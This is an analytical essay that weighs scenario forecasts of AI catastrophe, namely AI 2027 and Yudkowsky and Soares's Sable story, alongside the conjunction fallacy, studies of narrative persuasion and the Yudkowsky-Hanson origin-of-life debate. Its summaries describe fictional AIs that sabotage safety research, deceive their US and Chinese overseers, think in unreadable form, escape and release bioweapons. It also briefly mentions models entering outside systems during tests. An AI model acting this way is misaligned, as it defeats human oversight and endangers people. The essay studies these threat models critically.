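Forecasters can answer Gary Marcus's question about how a catastrophe would happen by writing a scenario forecast, which sets out the whole sequence of events with dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until the story splits into two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other people survive under the rule of a small elite.

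Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021 he published a similar but shorter story about the years up to 2026, which many readers later thought surprisingly accurate. His co-author Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, explained the reasons for the new one in August 2026 on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He thought that people often said AI might take over, but that hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. A specific story gives critics something definite to disagree with. It also feels more pressing than an abstract argument, and people are more likely to finish it.

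### Building *AI 2027*

The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame in which people play governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

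For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up the research in the story and progress accelerates. The team warn that this later part is much less certain. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The team thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

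In the story, OpenBrain's AI is helping the company improve its algorithms 50% faster by early 2026 than its staff could alone. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the company's best model, which intensifies the race between China and the United States. AI takes over coding and then research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging their safety work, somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

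If the committee votes to keep racing, the AI designs successors that share its own goals. Robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to let a jointly designed AI manage their rivalry, without realising that both sides' systems have been deceiving them. Once the machines no longer need people, they release a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and this works.

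The team wrote the hopeful ending second, partly because they feared that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write a version in which humanity had plenty of time to solve the safety problem, but couldn't find a political route to it that seemed realistic. Lifland counts this as something they learned from the exercise. Their failure is some evidence that such a slowdown would be difficult, though it may also show how hard it is to imagine good futures.

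Writing the forecast as a story also made it harder to correct. Lifland says that moving superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team's later calculations about dates changed the plot very little. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander admits that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change".

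### The likeliest year

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 to mean that the team expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

A forecaster's most likely year for an event can be earlier than her median. Suppose she gives the event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is only a 30% chance that the event will have happened by the end of that year. Her median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had roughly a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly.

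The individual events raise a similar problem. Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely option on the biggest questions, such as whether the AI would share human goals, and then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For example, they gave the AI one particular set of goals that he recalls considering perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

Choosing the most likely event every time would not have produced a realistic story either. Lifland imagines a wild development that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, because in each month it probably won't happen. Yet it has about a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few strange events, although adding more would have given critics more to mock.

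### The story of Sable

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story about an AI called Sable. The company that built it sets it to work on hard mathematical problems using an enormous number of chips. Sable thinks in a form that its makers can't read, and arranges to escape. It later spreads an engineered disease, and people hand over more and more of the economy to AI while they search for treatments. They die once Sable has no further use for them.

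Both stories therefore offer Marcus a mechanism, which involves biology and a long period in which people depend on the machines. *AI 2027* includes dates and numbers that events can contradict. Yudkowsky and Soares give no dates in the story of Sable, which they present as one illustration of their argument that everyone would die whatever route events took.

Lifland is less sure, and puts the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill all humans at below 50%, because keeping them alive would take very few of its resources. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he thinks the deaths in his own scenario's race ending are less likely than not, even if AI takes over.

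### Readers and critics

*AI 2027* attracted more attention than its writers had expected. Yoshua Bengio recommended it while noting that nobody has a crystal ball, and according to Lifland, some readers who thought it was wrong still found it worth reading. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it and was worried. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it had to. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The characters in the race ending follow much the same reasoning to disaster.

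Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, criticised in detail the calculations behind its dates. Lifland concedes that some of titotal's points were right and says the team changed their model in response, but he rejects the view that this kind of exercise has little value.

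CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* blames the spread of such stories in general on competition for attention, since a scary story draws a larger audience than a happy one. That could explain why *AI 2027* drew many more readers than duller forecasts.

Lifland was disappointed that readers argued so much about the year and wrote so few good alternatives, even though the team had offered thousands of dollars in prizes for them. The team was partly to blame, since it had put the year in the title.

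### Plots borrowed from films

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it is silly to dismiss a forecast as science fiction. In Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, he objects instead that the forecasts simplify events the way films do. In *The Imitation Game*, for example, Alan Turing and about six colleagues break the German codes after a sudden insight in a bar. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park and improved their methods over months.

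Lee, who was writing in 2024, mainly has Nick Bostrom's book in mind. He finds four film devices in the forecasts:

- **The moment that changes everything.** Bostrom imagined an AI that begins to redesign itself and soon becomes superintelligent. Lee counted more than 30 places where Meta had already used its own models to prepare training data for Llama 3.1. The company nevertheless credited 736 people with that model, against about 170 for Llama 2. He expects AI's share of the work to keep growing without any sudden break.
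- **The single supervillain.** A person playing chess against the best program will lose, but a person with her own copy of the program has a fair chance. Lee expects companies to sell access to millions of customers, who could then use AI to defend themselves.
- **The machine with a personality.** Waymo's driving software has no ambitions, and it starts afresh after each ride. Lee sees no reason why a scientific assistant should have goals beyond its user's.
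- **The misunderstood genius.** Turing could explain his ideas to other people. Lee thinks an AI could explain its plans too, so humans could keep the final decision.

One of his readers answered that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only after AI has taken over the last few steps that need people, and that companies that keep a human in charge will lose to those that don't. The first claim is strong. If people still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the job goes only ten times faster, but that limit disappears once people do none of it. Meta's growing headcount is therefore good evidence about 2024 but weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do the remaining human tasks.

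*AI 2027* avoids some of these devices. Its speed-up is gradual at first, its AI works in thousands of copies, and whole governments take part. But it keeps the decisive committee vote, the leaked memo and the one company ahead of all the others, and Lifland told AXRP that he had not thought much about a future with many different AIs. So Lee's criticism about the supervillain still applies. His point about goals has held up less well. He thought nobody would have a reason to let a scientific chatbot break into somebody else's data centre, but in the summer of 2026 models got into outside computer systems during tests because of their makers' mistakes.

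### The conjunction fallacy

Lee objects that forecasters leave too much out. Another objection is that they include too much detail, because each added detail makes a story less probable but may make it more convincing. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the classic experiments on this effect.

Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The probability that two things are both true can never exceed the probability that one of them is. Tversky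 and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and attributed it to people judging how well a description fits Linda instead of how many possibilities it covers.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. To check, the psychologists gave another group the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The fallacy became less common, but 57% of 75 students still committed it. Training in statistics also helped, though 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error.

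The experiments on forecasts are closer to the case of AI. One group estimated the probability of an event in 1983, and another estimated the probability of the same event together with a possible cause. The forecasters were 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The figures are geometric means, a type of average that keeps a few very high answers from dominating.

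| Who answered | Event | Added cause | Event alone | Event and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245 students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

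The professionals thought an invasion followed by a diplomatic break was more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason.

Since each person saw only one version, no individual forecaster contradicted herself, and the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. Those who read about Poland may have guessed too high because the story was persuasive, or those who didn't may have guessed too low because they forgot about Poland. Someone who becomes more worried after reading *AI 2027* may likewise be correcting her estimate or making an error. If the story reminded her of a route to disaster that she had overlooked, she should raise her estimate of the disaster in general, but her estimate of that exact story should be lower than her general estimate.

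Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned that using scenarios as the main way to judge probability could be highly misleading.

### One story and many

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening regardless of whether the others do. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A reader may find every step believable and still have to conclude that the whole story will probably not come true. If each step has a 95% chance instead, the chance that all ten happen is about 60%.

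Critics can misuse this arithmetic by counting steps that don't matter. Suppose each of the ten events has an 80% chance, but the disaster needs only three of them and the rest are details such as the month of a theft. The chance of all three happening is then about 51%. The steps in a story also usually aren't independent. An AI good enough to automate research is probably also good at hacking, so hacking deserves a higher probability once research has been automated.

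A disaster can also happen in several ways. Suppose five stories all end in catastrophe, no two of them can both come true, and each has a 2% chance. The probability that one of them happens is 10%. A critic could truthfully say that each story is 98% likely to be wrong, and the total risk would still be 10%. If she proved that one story was impossible and the other estimates stayed the same, the risk would fall only to 8%.

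She would do better to attack something all five stories need. If each requires superintelligence, and new evidence halves the chance that anyone will build it, then the probability of each story falls to 1% and the total to 5%. So arguments about whether AI can advance so far and so fast matter more than arguments about bioweapons or Chinese spies.

Adding up the probabilities of separate stories can overstate the total risk, because a writer can always invent another story and give it 2%. The stories that come to mind are also a biased selection. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar remarks that takeover stories are very easy to tell, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk. A slow loss of control through thousands of small decisions is harder to turn into a gripping story. Tversky and Kahneman also noted that people tend to overrate the probability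 of an outcome that requires a chain of likely steps, compared with one that could happen in many separate, unlikely ways. Someone who reads a single vivid scenario may therefore overestimate its probability and underestimate the combined probability of all the catastrophes that nobody has described.

### Whether stories change minds

If films had made the public afraid of AI, reminding people of those films ought to strengthen the fear. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe in Good Authority how they tested this in 2018 with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked people about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, and about which science fiction films they had seen. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not measurably increase opposition to them. Asking about the films first increased opposition only among people who had seen a great many, and who were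 already more opposed than others. These heavy viewers may also differ from other people in other ways, so the films may not have caused their original opposition.

Films may have more influence on what people can picture. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 students in non-technical subjects in Budapest. When asked to imagine a terrible future with AI, the students readily described one, often by naming *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Their descriptions of good futures were vague, such as better hospitals and more safety. They did not generally treat the films as predictions, but they thought milder versions of the problems might be real.

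Fiction can also affect what people think is justified. In three experiments described in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, without reducing their trust in politics.

Direct warnings about AI have clearer effects on opinion. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and questioned them before and after. There was overwhelming evidence that the readers' opinion of AI's effect on society worsened. They also had less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the forecasts. The other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI in different wordings, and describing the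 systems in human terms made little difference. Readers seem to have responded more to the articles' claims than to their style.

A talk can also change people's estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after they heard Soares present his book at Harvard and respond to a moderator's objections. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points, and nobody's estimate fell. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may not yet have known the best replies. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. It also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and Soares co-wrote the paper.

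The best evidence on stories specifically comes from research on other risks. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which people wrote a story, with an AI's help, about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. The first experiment (1,007 people) concerned cuts to science funding, and the second (894 people) concerned a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with people who read an expert's story on the same subject, the writers felt the risk was closer to them by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

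Their views on policy changed less consistently. Against the same comparison group, support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. A story can make a danger feel much nearer while hardly changing what people want done about it. This feeling does not depend on the danger being likely, since the researchers had asked everyone to suppose that the event had happened. Readers who find that *AI 2027* makes superintelligence feel real should allow for this effect before revising their estimates.

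Finally, critics worry that stories about extinction make people forget the harms that AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, those who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline after correction for multiple tests and disappeared in the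 third experiment. In every group of that last and largest experiment, people thought the present harms more likely than the existential ones.

This is good evidence that the average reader can worry about both, but as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments do not show what happens inside institutions. A government has a limited number of officials who understand AI. If a story like *AI 2027* persuades ministers to assign more of them to superintelligence, fewer will be left to deal with fraud, however worried the public remains about it.

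## The argument from the origin of life and natural selection

Defenders of catastrophic AI forecasts often answer the charge of absurdity with cases from history, and the oldest of these is the appearance of life. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson. The posts appear together in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky never set the argument out in numbered steps, but *The First World Takeover*, *Life's Story Continues* and a post from earlier that year amount to this:

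1. Before the first replicator (a molecule, or group of molecules, that makes copies of itself), the universe contained only things that formed by chance and happened to last, such as stars.
2. Replicators copied themselves with errors, and the better copiers spread. This was a new cause of order, because each improvement became the starting point for the next.
3. An observer who extended the earlier pattern would have expected more stars and rocks, and would have been completely wrong about what followed.
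4. AI that improves AI would be another new cause of order, because the thing that does the designing would be able to redesign itself.
5. Extending the pattern of past progress could therefore be just as wrong about AI.

Yudkowsky imagines a bodiless spirit watching the first nine billion years of the universe. When a replicator forms in a tidal pool, the spirit might expect it to fill the pool and stop. If someone described a squirrel, the spirit would think the idea insane, because nothing like a squirrel had ever existed and even the replicator had taken billions of years to form. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that he would have guessed better. He thinks the only way to foresee squirrels was to work out what copying with errors would lead to, since no earlier event resembled it.

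### Optimisation

Yudkowsky uses "optimisation" to mean hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. Jumbling the parts of a car at random would almost never produce something a person could travel in, so a process that regularly produces cars must be doing something better than jumbling. He measures the improbability of a result in bits, and each additional bit halves the share of possibilities that are good enough. Random sampling would produce a 40-bit result about once in a trillion tries. He would not expect chance alone to produce a 1,000-bit result anywhere in the universe.

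A combination lock shows why replication made such a difference. Suppose a lock has twenty dials with ten digits each. A thief who must get all twenty right at once may need 100 billion billion attempts, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, she needs at most 200. Replicators were the first things in the universe to preserve partial successes, because a slightly better copier left more copies of itself. A star that burned unusually long, by contrast, did not pass on its advantage to other stars.

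Yudkowsky treats this search as more important than mass or numbers, which are easier to measure. Suppose a replicator had a one in 10³⁰ chance of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself. An observer would now be ten billion times more likely to find one, but any mountain would still outweigh them all. Copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies, because they produced new designs. If someone had replaced several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells, the total mass of life would have plummeted, but evolution would have advanced by billions of years.

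He also distinguishes what does the designing from what is designed. Cats, for example, are a product of natural selection but did not improve it. He knows of only a few exceptions, the clearest being sex, which let evolution combine useful mutations from different individuals. Most of the great changes since the first replicator only brought more good designs within reach, as when cells in the same body began to specialise. People have improved their tools and methods of thinking, but the human brain, which does most of the designing, has stayed much the same. An AI that could rewrite its own design would have no such fixed part. If evolution and human history achieved so much without this kind of self-improvement, Yudkowsky wrote, "just imagine what's going to happen when we add recursion".

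### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed with the history, except that he suspected life began before the Earth formed. When Yudkowsky suggested that they might differ over emphasis, Hanson declined to argue about it. But he rejected Yudkowsky's view that past events were poor guides to self-improving AI and that forecasting it required a model of its causes.

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson points out that people always reason about a thing by picking out some of its features. They consider a hammer's length and the weight of its head to judge how hard it hits, but its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall. Comparing the hammer with a mask would be silly for the first purpose and sensible for the second, so no comparison is superficial in itself. For the arrival of machine minds, Hanson chose the features economists use to study innovation and growth, and he counted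 the arrival of humans, farming and industry as earlier cases of the same kind.

Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that Hanson had not explained where his categories came from. Someone might predict that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock because other people have, but a chemist who knew how the poison stops nerves from working muscles could predict it even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Hanson had also listed weight and volume as what determines the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit. Yudkowsky pointed out that a ten-foot pin has little of either and won't fit in the box, which people notice by picturing themselves trying to put it in. He thought people needed to picture causes in a similar way before grouping farming with self-improving AI.

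Yudkowsky is right about the pin, but finding a fault in someone else's category doesn't show that his own account of the causes is correct. His concept of "optimisation" also selects certain features, and he had largely developed it by himself. Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had tested the economists' concepts on many different cases over decades.

He had already tried to test Yudkowsky's. If changes to the designing process matter most, he reasoned, the largest jumps in the history of life should coincide with them. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record and found that perhaps two, the first cells and the arrival of sex, were changes of this kind. None was a change as basic as the start of natural selection itself. (Fossils could hardly show that one, since selection probably began before there were cells to fossilise.)

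Yudkowsky objected that nobody has a good measure of evolutionary progress. A new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better but need 10% more energy, and as it replaced the old kind, the number of wolves could fall. Complexity is no easier to use as a measure, because the liver fluke, a humble parasite, has a more elaborate life cycle than a frog. These difficulties are real, but they also make his theory very hard to test. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect the theory to. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted only rough, qualitative conclusions from it, and compared AI with the dawn of life only to indicate how large an event AI might be.

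### When an analogy supports a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that counting similarities doesn't separate good analogies from bad ones. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants. The similarities were real, but Reid had no reason to think any of them produced life on Earth.

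The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions for an argument by analogy. The shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the familiar case, and there must be no known difference that would break this connection in the new case. An argument that meets both conditions shows that its conclusion deserves investigation, but not that it is probable. Benjamin Franklin's 1749 argument about lightning is a good example. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, then wrote "Let the experiment be made" to find out whether lightning would also be drawn to metal points.

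Yudkowsky's argument does well on the first condition if the outcome is just a very large change. Biologists understand how copying with errors leads to new designs, and an AI that improved its own ability to design would also build on each success. The argument fails the condition if the outcome includes a takeover from a single place. Yudkowsky himself says that the first replicator had no partners to share improvements with and that nothing else in the universe was even trying. An AI would arrive in a world full of people, companies and other AIs, all of which can copy ideas. Hanson attributes life's huge lead over nonliving things to the extreme difficulty of passing innovations to them, but he expects rival AI projects to learn from each other.

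Another difference, according to one reader of *The First World Takeover*, is that the spirit was surprised because nothing it knew allowed for life, whereas Hanson already expected a drastic change and thought it would probably come from computer copies of human brains. The spirit's surprise is therefore no reason to distrust Hanson's forecast. Another reader observed that natural selection tests every design directly, by whether it survives, while a mind that designs by thinking relies on a model of the world that may be wrong. Having to stop and run experiments could therefore slow an AI down.

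Choosing which differences matter takes judgement, and advocates and critics will tend to pick the ones that suit them. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that people typically use analogies in fields they don't yet understand well enough for better arguments. The study of superintelligence fits that description fairly well.

### Before the first replicator

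The argument also assumes a sharp distinction between chance and selection. A reader objected that lifeless processes optimise too, since cracks follow the weakest path through a rock and streams take short routes to the sea. Yudkowsky's distinction still holds, because he thinks improvements did not accumulate from one thing to the next before selection began. A stream may deepen its own bed, but it doesn't produce other streams that inherit the improvement.

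The chemistry is a more serious problem for the argument. In one account of life's origin, something like RNA, a molecule that can both store information and speed up reactions, came together by chance. American Scientist's *The Origin of Life* calls this a large leap from the chemistry that preceded it. In the rival account, networks of reactions came first, and Scientific American's *How Life Arose on Earth* describes how they could have grown more complex on their own, with natural selection arriving later. If so, an observer would have seen order building up before anything copied itself, and extending that pattern would have misled her less. Yudkowsky allowed for this possibility, describing a chain of chemicals, each helping the next to form, that eventually closes into a circle. Nobody knows which account is right or, therefore, how sharp the break was.

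### How sudden the changes were

Most of the dates below come from the list Hanson used in 2008. *Origin of Cells* (2022) provides the dates for the first signs of life, the oldest of which are chemical traces in rock rather than fossils.

| Event | Years ago | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.5 billion | – |
| First signs of life | 3.8–3.4 billion | 0.7–1.1 billion |
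| Complex cells | 1.8 billion | 1.6–2 billion |
| Complex cells that reproduce sexually | 1.1 billion | 0.7 billion |
| Animals | 0.6 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Humans | 2 million | 0.6 billion |

None of this was sudden when measured in years. A visitor who came to Earth once every million years, starting from the earliest signs of life, would have found only simple cells on about the first 2,000 visits. She could reasonably have concluded that life was a minor chemical curiosity.

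The causes may still have appeared abruptly. A replicator could form in an instant. According to Nautilus' *In the Beginning There Was Computation*, the most important later steps may also have been large and sudden, as simpler replicators came to depend on each other and merged into more capable ones. Their consequences took a long time to develop. The precedent therefore supports the claim that a small, local event can eventually transform a planet, but gives no reason to expect this within a few years.

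"Sudden" also covers much longer periods in geology. A change that took 100,000 years would look instantaneous in most ancient rocks, yet it would give people about 4,000 generations to respond. The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts about a year, so support for that speed has to come from other evidence.

### Cases chosen in hindsight

There are very few of these events, and people disagree about which ones count. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) compares several lists of the essential steps towards humanity. The physicist Brandon Carter named two, and John Barrow and Frank Tipler named ten. Biologists drew up a separate list of eight "major transitions" for a different purpose.

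These lists contain the changes that mattered to us. A cell that captured a photosynthesising microbe more than a billion years ago founded a group that now includes over 500,000 species of land plants. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same between 90 and 140 million years ago, but biologists know of only three photosynthetic species descended from it. Someone who looks only at plants will overestimate how often such a capture transforms the world, because the one by *Paulinella* had little effect and many others may have left no trace.

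Hindsight can also make an event look bigger than it was. Most of the main groups of animals first appear in the fossil record during the Cambrian explosion, about 540 million years ago. Yudkowsky recalls a dispute in which one side said the differences between these groups were fairly small at the time. They look momentous now because we know what the descendants became.

Counting these events doesn't give a useful base rate. Five of the most popular candidates for essential steps came about 840 million years apart on average, which implies a chance of about one in eight million of another in any given century. No sensible critic would use that figure against AI forecasts, since engineers don't wait for random mutations, but defenders can't use the same events as evidence that great changes happen regularly.

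### Hard steps

Even a complete list would be biased, because every case comes from a planet where people eventually appeared. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, illustrates the problem with the example of a barn where either mice or rats are eating the wheat. An investigator sets a mousetrap and catches a mouse. This is not evidence for mice over rats, because the trap could not have caught a rat. Similarly, we cannot infer how often life arises from finding it on our own planet, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

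Carter then noticed a coincidence. Evolution took roughly four billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Sun burns steadily for about ten billion. Evolution and the physics of stars are unrelated, so it is odd that the two figures are so close. If intelligent life usually took much less time than the Sun allows, we should probably have appeared far earlier. If it usually takes much longer, most stars fail before it evolves on their planets. Where it does evolve in time, it is likely to appear after a good part of the available time has passed. Carter concluded that our evolution included one or two highly improbable steps, and suggested the genetic code and the last great development of the human brain as candidates.

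Suppose that a million planets each stay habitable for ten billion years, and that intelligent life requires two successive steps, each taking 100 billion years on average. Neither step happens on about 905,000 planets, only the first happens on about 90,000, and both happen on about 4,700. On those 4,700, intelligent observers appear on average about two thirds of the way through the habitable period.

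More generally, the chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* grows roughly as *t* to the power *n*. On planets where all *n* steps are completed in time, the last one comes on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Carter had assumed that the Earth would remain habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily. In later models, complex life has only another 1 to 1.9 billion years, so humans arrived 70–80% of the way through, which fits a larger number of steps. Carter revised his estimate accordingly in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

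The model considerably weakens Yudkowsky's third premise. An observer who expected the old pattern to continue would have been wrong on Earth, but right until the end on 905,000 of the million planets. We remember the change on Earth because we are among its results.

The dates don't show how difficult the steps were, either. On any planet with observers, each step must have happened within the habitable period, whether it normally takes 100 billion years or 100 trillion, and several such steps tend to be spread fairly evenly across that period. But the model applies only to the wait for each step. It doesn't imply that replication has smaller consequences once replicators exist, and it can't be used to estimate how long engineers will take to build something they are trying to build.

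### Other reasons an event might happen only once

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They accept that the five usual candidates (life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) fit the model's even spacing, with gaps of 0.5 to 1.4 billion years. But biologists call these steps improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, and there are other explanations for that.

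Earlier or later attempts may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils, as *Paulinella* easily could. The first success may also have taken up all the available room or destroyed the conditions that made it possible. For instance, life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen, which would ruin the chemistry a second origin would need.

Mills and colleagues suggest that humans came so late because the Earth was unfit for complex life for most of its history and became suitable in stages. Each evolutionary step may have been likely once conditions allowed it. They present their model as a testable alternative to Carter's and don't claim to have disproved his.

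If they are right, the transitions become better precedents, because each would be the normal result of certain conditions. An observer who tracked those conditions could have predicted the transitions better than one who noted only that the Earth had contained nothing but microbes for two billion years. For AI, that favours watching what self-improvement would depend on, such as the share of AI research that AI can do. But on this account the transitions also had to wait for the slowest condition to be met. Animals could not evolve faster to make up for a lack of oxygen, and AI that designs better AI might similarly have to wait for factories or power stations.

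### Possibility, probability and speed

The history of life is good evidence that very large changes can happen even after a long period without one. A critic who rules out superintelligence because it would be unprecedented is making the spirit's mistake, whether the transitions in that history were flukes or the expected result of changing conditions. But the same reply could be used to defend a forecast of any other unprecedented event, and most such events will never happen.

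To conclude that AI will bring such a change, one needs to know how strongly improvements in AI would lead to further improvements. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible another *k* times as large. The total never exceeds twice the first round if *k* stays at 0.5, or ten times the first round if *k* stays at 0.9. If *k* stays at 1.1, the fiftieth round is more than 100 times as large as the first, and the growth continues until something runs out. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI either to fizzle or to explode, because only a narrow range of values of *k* would give anything in between. One cannot infer from replicators what *k* is for AI, or whether it would stay the same as the easy improvements ran out.

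Carter has a better argument about speed than the one from dates. He calculated how fast natural selection could work in a large population that reproduces sexually, where many useful mutations can spread at once. The number of generations needed for a major change is roughly the natural logarithm of the amount of information in the genome, divided by the advantage of each mutation. For humans the logarithm is about 20, so with an advantage of 1% the change takes about 2,000 generations, or some 40,000 years. Carter concluded that evolution had taken tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if selection had always favoured the present outcome. Selection instead mostly favoured whatever helped at the time.

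Engineers do work towards an outcome they have chosen, so the billions of years in the table are no reason to think that AI must develop slowly. But Carter's figure applies to an ideal case in which every step brings an immediate advantage. AI researchers don't know the route in advance, and some steps may bring no benefit until several others are in place.

Hanson accepted Yudkowsky's account of the first replicator in every important respect, but he gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

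## The argument from the emergence of human intelligence

Humans are a much more recent precedent than the first replicator. People and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived six or seven million years ago, and their brains have the same main parts. Yet only humans built cities, nuclear weapons and spacecraft, and the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends on human decisions. Defenders of catastrophic AI forecasts infer that a fairly small improvement in a mind can enormously increase its power, and that AI developers could cross a similar threshold without much warning.

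The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. Her figures, with approximate brain volumes, show that the physical difference is modest. The chimpanzee neuron count is estimated from brain size.

| Species | Brain volume | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 90 cm³ | 6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 400 cm³ | 28 billion |
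| Human | 1,350 cm³ | 86 billion |

Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size, so it looks like a larger version of an ordinary primate brain.

Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, observes that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee multiplied the number of neurons by about as much as the step from chimpanzee to human. By the figures in the table, the step to humans was the smaller of the two. The step to chimpanzees had little effect on the world, but the step to humans changed the whole planet. Alexander compares this with language models, where GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as GPT-2. Perhaps most such increases will bring ordinary improvements and one of them will bring something like the human jump.

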